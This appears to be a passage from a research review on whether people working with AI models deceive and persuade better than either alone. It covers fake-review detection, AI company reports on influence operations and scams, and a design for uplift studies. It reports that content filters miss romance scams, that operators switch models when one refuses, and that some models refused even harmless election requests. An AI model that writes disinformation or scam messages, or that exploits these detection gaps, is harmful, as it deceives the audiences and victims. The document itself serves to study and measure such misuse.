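AI-written fake reviews are just as hard to spot. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people distinguished them from real reviews with 50.8 per cent accuracy, and language models did no better. *Genuine or Fake?* reports 53.2 per cent accuracy among 151 consumers. In both studies, people were especially bad at recognising negative fakes. Meng and colleagues found that readers distrust praise, so it may be easier to attack a competitor with fake reviews than to promote one's own product.

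No experiment seems to have tested fake reviews that a person and a model wrote together. Detection accuracy is already so close to chance that a team could make its reviews only slightly harder to spot, though it might still make them better at selling the product.

A team might have more of an advantage over AI alone on a website that screens out machine-written text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested such screening on academic reviews. The best detector flagged 70 per cent of reviews written entirely by AI, 4.6 per cent of those written by a person and polished by AI, and 0.2 per cent of those written by a person alone. The team therefore evades detection far more often than AI alone but slightly less often than a person alone, so this isn't synergy. The person also has to draft every review in full, so the team loses most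 of AI's speed.

### What each member could add

The model's most obvious contribution to a lie is fluent writing, which the rewriting experiments test directly. They also provide some evidence on consistency. After other readers checked whether the rewritten stories still fitted the original events, Pfründer and colleagues discarded 70 of the human rewrites and none of Llama's. But none of these experiments tested whether the model helps people keep to a story under questioning, which is harder than keeping to it while rewriting.

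A person contributes a goal, but can give it to the model in one sentence, and in the experiments the researchers supplied it. A person's willingness to lie matters more, because safeguards can make a model refuse. GPT-5.2, the fourth newer model that Costello and colleagues tested, argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21 per cent of conversations and more often argued against it, so people ended up believing it 14 points less. A person willing to write the lie could easily do better than a model like that working alone.

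The other three newer models complied in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations, so a deceiver could have switched models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 13 older models tested also complied with requests for election disinformation. The few that refused turned down harmless requests about elections too.

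Safeguards are also less likely to work when the person supplies the lie, since a model asked to improve a story usually can't check whether it happened. Friendly deception is hard to recognise too. Gressel and colleagues ran simulated scam conversations through Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta. It flagged 98 per cent of the tax scams but only 2 per cent of the romance scams, and the alerts in the romance scams were about harmless messages.

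Private facts may be the most valuable thing a person can add, but nobody has tested their effect. The invented stories were about strangers' lives, so neither the liars nor the models knew anything that readers could have checked. Someone lying to an employer or an insurer knows which records exist and what the recipient has already heard. A model without that information might add a convincing detail that the recipient could disprove with a phone call.

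## Observed use in propaganda, scams and campaigns

Propagandists and scammers can divide the work between people and AI however they like, whereas experimenters fix the division in advance. Their choices therefore show what they find AI useful for, but not whether it actually helps. The best-documented case is a Russian-backed website that switched to using AI partway through its operation. Most of the other evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

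### A propaganda site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. They analysed the 22,889 articles it published from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories almost word for word from a few outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the copying stopped and some of the published articles contained notes from the model, one of which named GPT-3.

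After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. That rise can be attributed to AI only if nothing else affecting output changed at about the same time, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something might have. The operators could have hired more staff, for example. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch. Comparing against those months would have made the increase look bigger, so the researchers used the busier period before the slump as their main baseline.

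AI may have given the operators more to publish. It probably saved them little writing time, because they had been copying articles and writing almost nothing themselves. Copying limited them to articles that already had the slant they wanted, and only a few outlets supplied those. The model could translate a Russian article or add the slant to a mainstream one. It also scored articles for importance, which may have saved someone the job of choosing among them.

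The range of topics also seems to have widened. Wack and colleagues estimated each article's mix of 28 topics and calculated its entropy, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mix becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows only that individual articles mixed more topics, because a site could cover all 28 and still average zero if each article stuck to one. The researchers also used a classifier to score articles for particular subjects. Between June and October 2023, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The Israel-Hamas war began that October, but sizeable increases remained after the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

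To test persuasiveness, they surveyed 880 American adults using articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible with either set. This fits Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as the originals.

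With only ten articles in each set, a few unusually strong or weak ones could hide a real difference. The sets also differed in both writer and source material. Journalists at RT and similar outlets wrote the older articles, while the newer ones were rewrites of stories from a different mix of outlets. Testing each rewrite against its source article would isolate what the model contributed.

People and AI produced DCWeekly together, but its rewritten articles were close to the AI-alone condition. The operators told the model what slant to take, such as favouring Republicans or being cynical about NATO. Some articles went online with the model's notes about those instructions still attached, so nobody can have read those articles carefully. The site is evidence that propagandists can publish more without a measurable loss of persuasiveness, but not that human editing helped.

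People may have contributed more to the stories that spread. DCWeekly also helped to circulate over a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, which Wack and colleagues describe as carefully crafted. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make such stories look credible. If so, the survey mostly tested supporting material rather than the invented stories.

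### What propagandists hand over and what they keep

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine sets of influence operations that used Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers similar uses of ChatGPT. In nearly all these cases, people decided what to say and about whom, and the model wrote the text.

The operation with the highest rating for reach also relied on people for much of its writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT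 to make fake leaked documents. But they used it mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The table compares this operation with three others. Both companies rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category 6. Category 4 means the content reached mainstream media.

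| Operation | Who chose the message | Who wrote the text | Who distributed it | Documented reach | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator in the capital | Claude, from the operator's talking points | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Daily broadcasts; Category 4 | Anthropic |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | The agency, apparently for paying clients | Claude, from standard instructions | The agency's own sites and fake accounts on X | At least 8,913 articles, little engagement; Category 2 | Anthropic |
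| Comments by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network | A Russian-speaking user | ChatGPT | Accounts on X and Telegram, some with many followers | 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch; Category 3 | OpenAI |
| Fake research centre in Latin America | Russian operators | Largely local employees | The centre and, by the operators' account, news outlets | Category 5 | OpenAI |

The Rybar case is close to an experiment. The user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts on X. The most-viewed tweet got more than 2,000 times as many views as the least-viewed. The account that posted the former had over 600,000 followers, and the account that posted the latter had 827. OpenAI concludes that the accounts mattered more than the text. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording is unlikely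 to explain such a large gap. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because its product writes text, but Anthropic's cases also suggest it. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, and state media had the widest audiences.

The most valuable thing an operator brings may therefore be access to an audience, which the experiments on political messages didn't test.

Some operations also had human editors. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into articles for Russian state media. Anthropic compares the model's role in such newsrooms to a sub-editor's, and says it let one staff member produce far more than they could alone. In an operation that OpenAI banned, a user wrote articles on African politics with ChatGPT and gave it their manager's edits and detailed feedback in Russian.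 Many of the articles then appeared on African news sites under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist. This operation is the closest real-world counterpart to the experiments in which professionals edited AI drafts, but there is no record of whether the manager's edits made the articles more persuasive.

Readers never see much of the work AI does for propagandists. The operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded political loyalty and to recommend which staff to keep or fire. Iranian state institutions used it for campaign plans and operating manuals. Experiments that compare finished messages don't measure this help, which may let a small group do work that once needed a staffed office.

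Propagandists also still copy text when they could generate it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute that used ChatGPT for posts promoting its website. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the site, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. Copying real research made the institute look authoritative with almost no effort, so better AI writing might not have helped it much. Its promotional posts typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

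### Scams and covert recruitment

Scammers often use AI to translate messages and adjust their style. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that posed as law firms offering to recover money for victims of earlier scams. Its members most often used ChatGPT to translate the private messages they exchanged with targets, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. Fraudsters could already use translation software before ChatGPT, so it may have helped them less than it appears.

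A romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, also probably run from Cambodia, divided the work into stages. Social media advertisements written with ChatGPT led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Targets then moved to Telegram, where human workers and automated messages continued the conversation. Someone posing as a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to pay more and more. Chinese-speaking supervisors also used ChatGPT to communicate with their Indonesian-speaking staff.

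This resembles the telemarketing experiment in which a chatbot found interested customers and people made the sale. The scammers may have kept people on the later stages because those conversations are harder, or because they already employed the staff. Their messages to ChatGPT suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

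The clearest case of complementary skills was an attempt to recruit informants in Syria who had access to Uyghur fighters. The operator, who Anthropic believes was working in China's interests, spoke no Arabic. Claude helped assess which people might be approachable, wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and checked the wording in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert.

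The operator supplied the goal, the source material and an offer of payment, while the model supplied the language and much of the analysis. Without AI, the operator would have needed an interpreter, so augmentation seems very likely. Synergy is harder to judge, because the model might have managed the conversations just as well without anyone relaying messages. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

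### Operations that mostly ran themselves

Several operations from 2026 needed little human work after setup. In Bangladesh, one person wrote a program that had Claude invent news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. The program produced at least 100 batches, all supporting the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. Other software turned the text into videos and scheduled them for YouTube.

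The operator intended the videos for rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic found matching videos on several platforms but no evidence of a wider audience. It still rated the operation Category 3, above the French agency's 70 websites, because the scale measures how far content spreads between platforms and communities rather than how many people see it.

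A Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps automated conversations on a much larger scale. Anthropic found that more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, and those people had no way of knowing which profiles were real. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time. The conversations looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled.

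The company still recruited real people, about one for every three AI characters. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which the AI characters couldn't do. When they sent messages, their only part in the writing was to tap one of three replies offered by a smaller model. The company could probably have compared how much users spent after talking to these workers and after talking to the AI alone, but Anthropic reports no such comparison and no total for what users paid.

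Phishing has moved in the same direction. Anthropic describes a group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian intelligence. The group used AI to set up and send phishing emails and to monitor the results. A human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions driving the process. People still chose the targets, which included government and military organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group obtained mail records from at least eight organisations. This is far more serious than getting someone to click a link, but it depended on technical methods as well as the emails, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive the emails were.

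AI models lack personal relationships but can imitate them. An operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that AI was involved. People stayed in charge of other parts of the operation, where a committee approved content and managers reviewed corrections.

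### What the companies can't see

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they can't show how common any arrangement of people and AI is. Automated operations may also be easier to detect, because a program that requests identical batches leaves a clear pattern. Someone who works on one message at a time looks much more like an ordinary user, so careful human-AI teams may be under-represented.

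Company reports based only on activity on the company's own models also miss operators who run models on their own computers. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had four small models write 11,520 replies to online debates in the voices of eight political characters. All four could run on consumer hardware. He concludes that small groups could fully automate propaganda production. The study didn't measure persuasion, and the model that judged the replies was a version of one of the four that wrote them, so the evidence is stronger on feasibility than on quality. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) may cover somewhat more than other companies' reports, because it also draws on investigations of security breaches. It describes attackers shifting towards "industrial-scale" use of generative AI.

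A company may also be unable to track a message once someone has posted it. OpenAI couldn't establish how the comments generated by the Rybar user reached the accounts that posted them. Public view counts are unreliable because operators can fake them. A Turkish company built a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections with about a thousand fake accounts, and Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister. Operators' reports to their superiors are also unreliable, since operators have a reason to exaggerate. Even an accurate count of real viewers wouldn't show how many of them changed their minds.

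A campaign's low reach doesn't prove that its writing was poor. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, whose AI-written comments mostly drew little or no response. Many accounts in the second campaign's wider network had few or no followers, so even very persuasive comments from them would probably have failed.

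The companies can't observe what the same operators would have achieved without AI. The closest comparison comes from cases where a model refuses to help. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead, and the posts that OpenAI found had almost no audience. But the user's reports described an organisation with hundreds of staff that also ran Chinese models on its own computers, so the campaign may still have used AI.

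## How to test whether AI helps people misuse persuasion

Unlike company reports on banned accounts, an experiment can show what people would have achieved without AI. But AI developers and government researchers have mostly published persuasion experiments that test models working alone. None of the experiments described below includes novices or experts working with a model, so they can't show whether a person makes the model more dangerous.

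### What developers and governments test now

In December 2023, the first version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks listed persuasion as one of four categories to track, each graded from low to critical. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories and no longer includes persuasion. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of capabilities for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

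In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered persuasion again, under the name "harmful manipulation". It listed this as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The category includes influence operations and election interference. However, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no danger levels for manipulation, though it does for the other three risks, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced another revision of the Preparedness Framework, but the changes it describes concern monitoring, alignment and security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

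OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit, because a test before release can't measure an operation's reach. But monitoring misses the same things as the reports on banned accounts.

Manipulation probably returned as a risk category largely because of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which falls under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its new framework partly to comply with the code, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the same four risk categories in its example of a safety framework. The Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, which is a problem for testers because they can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it.

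Google's danger level for manipulation is also exploratory. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over people's interactions with it, and severe harm is likely to result. That covers a chatbot that a scammer uses on victims. It doesn't obviously cover an article that a propagandist writes with the model, because the article's readers never interact with the model.

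Google's tests have the same focus. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive, and a control group read cards that argued for one side. The AI worked alone in both chat conditions, and Akbulut and colleagues say they didn't assess AI as a tool for producing content for influence campaigns.

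In the policy conversations, the model with manipulative instructions used techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies, compared with 8.8 per cent for the other model. But people who talked to the two models didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. Counting manipulative phrases is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, but it seems to be a poor substitute for measuring how a model affects them.

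Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tested AI alone against people alone, including in work by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues where debaters and canvassers had no AI help during conversations. Anthropic published a study of its models' persuasiveness in 2024. Its reports on banned accounts describe many people working with Claude, but have no comparison group.

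### How uplift studies work

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model, let both groups use their other usual tools, and compare the results. If the task is dangerous, they substitute a harmless one that needs the same skills.

OpenAI's levels for chemical and biological weapons show what such a study might have to establish. At the lowest level, a model gives experts only minor help. At the middle level, it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. At the top level, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. To place a model on this scale, a developer needs evidence about novices with AI, experts with AI and AI alone. To test for the middle level, a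 study could give a model to a random half of a group of science graduates and count how many in each half complete a harmless laboratory procedure.

Tests of persuasion need a different design from tests of laboratory procedures in two respects. The success of a laboratory procedure doesn't depend on an audience, but researchers have to try a message on readers, so they need a sample of writers and a much larger sample of readers. They should also include an AI-alone condition, which is easy to run because a model can already write and send a message without help.

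Google measures the harm a model adds against a baseline of a world without generative AI. That is the right comparison for the total effect of AI on misuse, but each new model's result then includes help that people could already get from older ones. To isolate a new model's contribution, a developer would also have to test people with the best model already available to the public.

### Five conditions and three quantities

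A reasonable design compares five conditions: novices alone, novices with AI, experts alone, experts with AI, and AI alone with the best prompt the researchers can find. Experts are people who persuade for a living, ideally in the same format and for the same kind of audience as in the study. The researchers randomly assign writers to work with or without AI, and readers to read text from one of the five conditions.

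The invented scores below are the points by which a message moves the average reader.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone (H) | 3 | 10 |
| AI alone (A) | 9 | 9 |
| Team (T) | 7 | 11 |
| Uplift (T − H) | 4 | 1 |
| Team's gain over AI alone (T − A) | −2 | 2 |
| Synergy (T − the higher of H and A) | −2 | 1 |

Comparing human-AI teams with AI alone shows whether testing the model by itself would underestimate what people can do with it. Here, it would underestimate what experts can do.

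Novices could score 9 by submitting the AI's text unedited, so a developer should report the higher of the novice-AI team score and the AI-alone score as what a novice could achieve.

### Why the team has to beat both members

Suppose the experts' team had scored 9.5. It would have beaten AI alone by half a point, and a study without an expert-alone condition might have reported that expertise and AI work well together, even though the experts would have done better without the model. Leaving out the AI-alone condition would also hide that the novices made the model's text worse.

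Comparing the team with whichever scored higher, the person or the model, can bias the result against the team. When the two are equally good, the higher score is too high by an average of 0.56 times the standard error of each score, because of luck. If both have a true success rate of 54 per cent and there are 25 readers per condition, about as many as in the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the higher score will average nearly 60 per cent. A team that is truly 2 points better will therefore tend to look worse. With 9,700 readers per condition, the bias is only 0.3 points.

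This bias hides synergy, but a similar mistake can make synergy appear where there is none. If researchers try eight equally good ways for people to work with the model, each on 1,000 readers, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.2 points too high by luck alone. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight instructions for the AI-alone condition makes AI alone look too strong for the same reason.

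Researchers should choose the instruction and the way of working in a pilot study, keep them unchanged, and test them again on new readers. They should also commit in advance to comparing the team with the human alone and with AI alone, and claim synergy only if the team is significantly better in both comparisons. They don't need to correct for running two tests, because the claim requires both results to be significant. Reporting both differences with their confidence intervals is more informative than reporting a single synergy score.

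### How many readers and writers

In the phishing experiment, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on the AI's emails and 56 per cent on the team's. To tell such rates apart, the number of readers needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, meaning that if there were no real difference, the test would wrongly find one 5 per cent of the time. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.54 and 0.56, this gives

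n = 7.84 × (0.2484 + 0.2464) / 0.0004 ≈ 9,700

Larger differences need far fewer readers.

| True rates | Readers per condition |
|---|---|
| 54% and 56% | 9,700 |
| 54% and 59% | 1,540 |
| 54% and 64% | 380 |
| 54% and 74% | 90 |

A claim of synergy needs more readers, because the team has to beat both the human alone and AI alone in separate tests. If the true rate is 54 per cent for the human alone and for AI alone, and 56 per cent for the team, the chance of passing both tests with 9,700 readers per condition is only about 69 per cent. Getting that chance back to 80 per cent takes about 12,000 readers per condition.

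Five conditions with 9,700 readers each would need 48,500 people. Paying each of them for three minutes at £12 an hour, a common rate for online research in Britain, would cost about £29,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

Recruiting enough writers is harder than recruiting enough readers. Suppose individual writers' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 50 writers in each of two conditions, randomly assigning writers gives the difference between conditions a standard error of 1 point, even with unlimited readers. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80 per cent power requires a standard error of about 0.7 points, so no number of readers would be enough. With 200 writers per condition, about 19,000 readers per condition would be enough, but finding 400 professional persuaders for one study is probably unrealistic.

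Researchers need fewer writers if each person writes on one subject with AI and on another without it, because comparing people with themselves makes the estimate of uplift much more precise. The order should be random, since people may improve with practice or carry ideas over from the model. This design helps much less when comparing the team with AI alone, because no person writes in the AI-alone condition.

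Researchers may do better to decide first how large a difference would change a decision. If a developer would add safeguards only for a human-AI team that beat AI alone by 5 percentage points or more, a study that rules out such a gain is useful even if it can't distinguish 54 from 56 per cent.

### Giving each condition a fair chance

A fair test of human-AI teams gives people time to practice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave their debaters three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research before the first experiment. People working with a model need comparable time to learn what it does badly and which instructions improve its writing, preferably with feedback on how readers responded. People working alone should get the same hours and feedback, because otherwise the results will mix the benefit of AI with the benefit of practice.

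Participants' pay should depend on their effect on readers. In the same experiments, debaters and the best lay people earned £15 per conversation multiplied by the ratio of their effect to AI's, an average of between £8 and £10. In a team condition, this would also give people a reason to leave a good draft alone. The instructions should tell them that they may submit the draft unchanged. The instructions in Zhang and Gosline's advertising experiment didn't, and probably encouraged rewriting. Recording every edit would show how many people left the draft unchanged.

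AI alone needs as much preparation as the experts. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people might later get from it. A weak instruction is especially misleading in a study of teams, because people who only make up for it will appear to create synergy. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight instructions for getting people to sign a petition. The best raised signing by 23.7 percentage points and the worst by 16.2. That 7.5-point gap is larger than any gain a team is likely to have over a well-instructed model.

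Refusals can also create a false impression of synergy. Suppose a model's messages score 10 but it refuses half of all requests, and a person alone scores 6. If a refusal counts as zero, AI alone averages 5. If the person uses the model's message when there is one and writes their own otherwise, the team averages 8. The team beats both members by at least 2 points, although the person hasn't improved any of the model's messages. That is a real advantage for someone with bad intentions, but it arises because this model refuses some requests, and another model might not. Researchers should therefore report results both with refusals included and for completed messages only. They should also keep people whose model refused in the team condition, because dropping them would leave out the cases in which safeguards worked.

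Refusals matter less if people can switch to a model that complies. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as supporting radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request without any tricks to get around its safeguards. A government that wants to know what misuse is possible should let participants use any public model and switch when one refuses. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to test that model with its safeguards, and also without them to find the upper limit of what it can do.

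### Attitudes and actions

Most of the experiments on political persuasion measured attitudes, assuming that whatever changes more minds also changes more behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested that assumption in April 2026 and found little support for it. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, facial recognition or child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page. A control group talked to AI about something neutral.

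AI had a large effect on what people did, raising the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by an average of 8 pence.

However, the AI conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight instructions. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. Conditions in which participants reported learning more in total changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but didn't produce more signatures (−0.15 and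 −0.16).

One possible reason is that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Supporters don't need more facts, but they may need encouragement to sign. The most effective instruction let the model choose among several techniques, including helping people plan when and how to act.

The correlations are weak evidence because they rest on so few conditions. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. The eight instructions also differed much less in their effects on signing than in their effects on attitudes, so ranking them by signatures is less reliable. The result also conflicts with the review of 317 studies in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral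 Outcomes*, where the relative effectiveness of different messages was very similar for attitudes and behaviour. The contrasting results for information are more convincing than the correlations because they appeared in both experiments and the researchers planned that analysis before running the second.

Akbulut and colleagues found a similar mismatch when comparing countries. Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen their opinions about policies and supplements, but more likely to commit money or take another step. These figures count everyone who changed their opinion or acted, whether or not AI was the reason, so Indian participants may have been more willing to act whatever they had read.

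All this weakens the case for using attitude change to decide whether a team beats AI alone. A person might add little to an argument and still know how to ask for a signature, or when to stop explaining. This possibility is speculative, and the professional fundraisers who competed against AI raised much less money than it did. But a test that measures only attitudes couldn't detect such a contribution. Researchers should measure the action that the misuse aims to produce, such as a click or a payment in a study of scams. They should measure attitudes only where the aim is to change beliefs, as it often is in propaganda. The instruction for AI alone has to suit the same outcome, because one chosen for its effect on attitudes would make AI look weaker at getting signatures than it is.

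### Cost per success

As in the phishing experiments, a small gain may not repay the time it takes, so researchers should record how long people spend on each message. If a writer or reviewer spends t hours on each message at an hourly wage of w, the model and delivery cost c per message, and a share p of messages succeed, then

cost per success = (w × t + c) / p

The study should also give some writers a time limit instead of a message limit. People may use the model quite differently when they have an hour to get as many successes as possible than when they are asked for one good text.

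### Ethics

Testers need harm that is realistic enough to be informative but small enough to be acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, investment funds and supplements in their experiments. Participants believed they were giving up part of a bonus of a few dollars, and afterwards they had to watch a video and pass a quiz about what had really happened. The petitions in the April 2026 study were real, which makes the result more convincing but means the deception has a lasting effect. The models were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and explaining this afterwards doesn't by itself remove a participant's name from a petition. An ethics board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the study, and all participants consented.

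Studying human-AI teams is also risky because researchers train people to persuade or deceive with AI and find out which methods work best. They can reduce the danger by using harmless topics and by publishing the success rates without the most effective instructions, although other researchers then can't fully check the work. Professional persuaders may also object to writing deceptive messages, and those who agree may not be typical.

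### Keeping up with new models

A full study could easily take longer than the time between model releases. Researchers can avoid repeating much of it by keeping the texts that people wrote without AI and showing them to new readers alongside each new model's output. They shouldn't reuse the old readers' scores, because opinions and events change, and a message about immigration may work differently a year later.

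AI alone is also quick to retest, but the team conditions are slow because they need new writers with time to learn the new model. Google repeats its full assessment when a new version of a model has meaningful new abilities, and a similar rule would work here. Developers could test every model alone and repeat the team conditions whenever the AI-alone score rises by, say, 3 points. Old results about teams are most likely to be misleading after such a rise, because editing that improved the last model's drafts may make the new model's drafts worse.

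Developers would also have to repeat the test for different audiences and subjects. Compared with the cards, Gemini 3 Pro was very effective in the investment experiments and least effective in the supplement experiments. Part of this difference may come from the cards rather than the model, because the cards worked unusually well for supplements, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary people. Even so, a developer who had tested only supplements would have concluded that the model was barely persuasive.

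## Threat models: who gains most from AI assistance

A developer who can't test every kind of misuse has to decide which kind to worry about most. One common view is that AI adds most to misuse in the hands of experts, such as experienced propagandists and fraudsters. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Experts are better than novices at judging AI output.
2. Experts know useful things that the model doesn't.
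3. The quality of the text limits how much harm it does.

Either of the first two claims would explain how an expert with AI could beat AI alone, and the third would make that advantage important. But even if all three are true, it doesn't follow that experts gain most from AI, because they were already dangerous without it. If AI takes a novice from 4 points to 8 and an expert from 10 to 12, the expert is still more persuasive, but the novice has gained twice as much.

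### Where the idea comes from

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns and concluded that it did best with "an adept operator and editor". How much help it needed depended on the task. GPT-3 needed little help to write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. For messages meant to change people's views, the researchers used a human-machine team. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. This shows that a team's messages could persuade, but not that human selection made them more persuasive.

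Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote the report, told Axios that GPT-3's real power was its ability to scale, since operators could try many variants of a message and see what worked. That is a reason to expect gains from volume and testing more than from expert editing.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected both skilled and unskilled propagandists to benefit. Lower writing costs would attract new people to propaganda, and firms that sell propaganda could gain an edge by automating. Skilled operators would be in demand to catch errors as long as models were unreliable, but more reliable models would let less skilled people work with less oversight. The argument that experts would benefit therefore depended partly on the errors of models that are now long out of date.

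Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues also worked out when AI saves a propagandist money. If a share p of the model's posts is usable, AI is cheaper once a person can review more than 1/p posts in the time it takes to write one. If 20 per cent are usable, for example, reviewing has to be more than five times as fast as writing. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) developed this into a fuller model and also found that fairly unreliable output is good enough to save money.

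When nearly every post is usable, the operator may not need a reviewer. Suppose a review costs 10 cents and one post in 100 would cause trouble. Reviewing every post then saves money only if that trouble would cost more than $10. It probably would for an established news site, but may not for a throwaway account.

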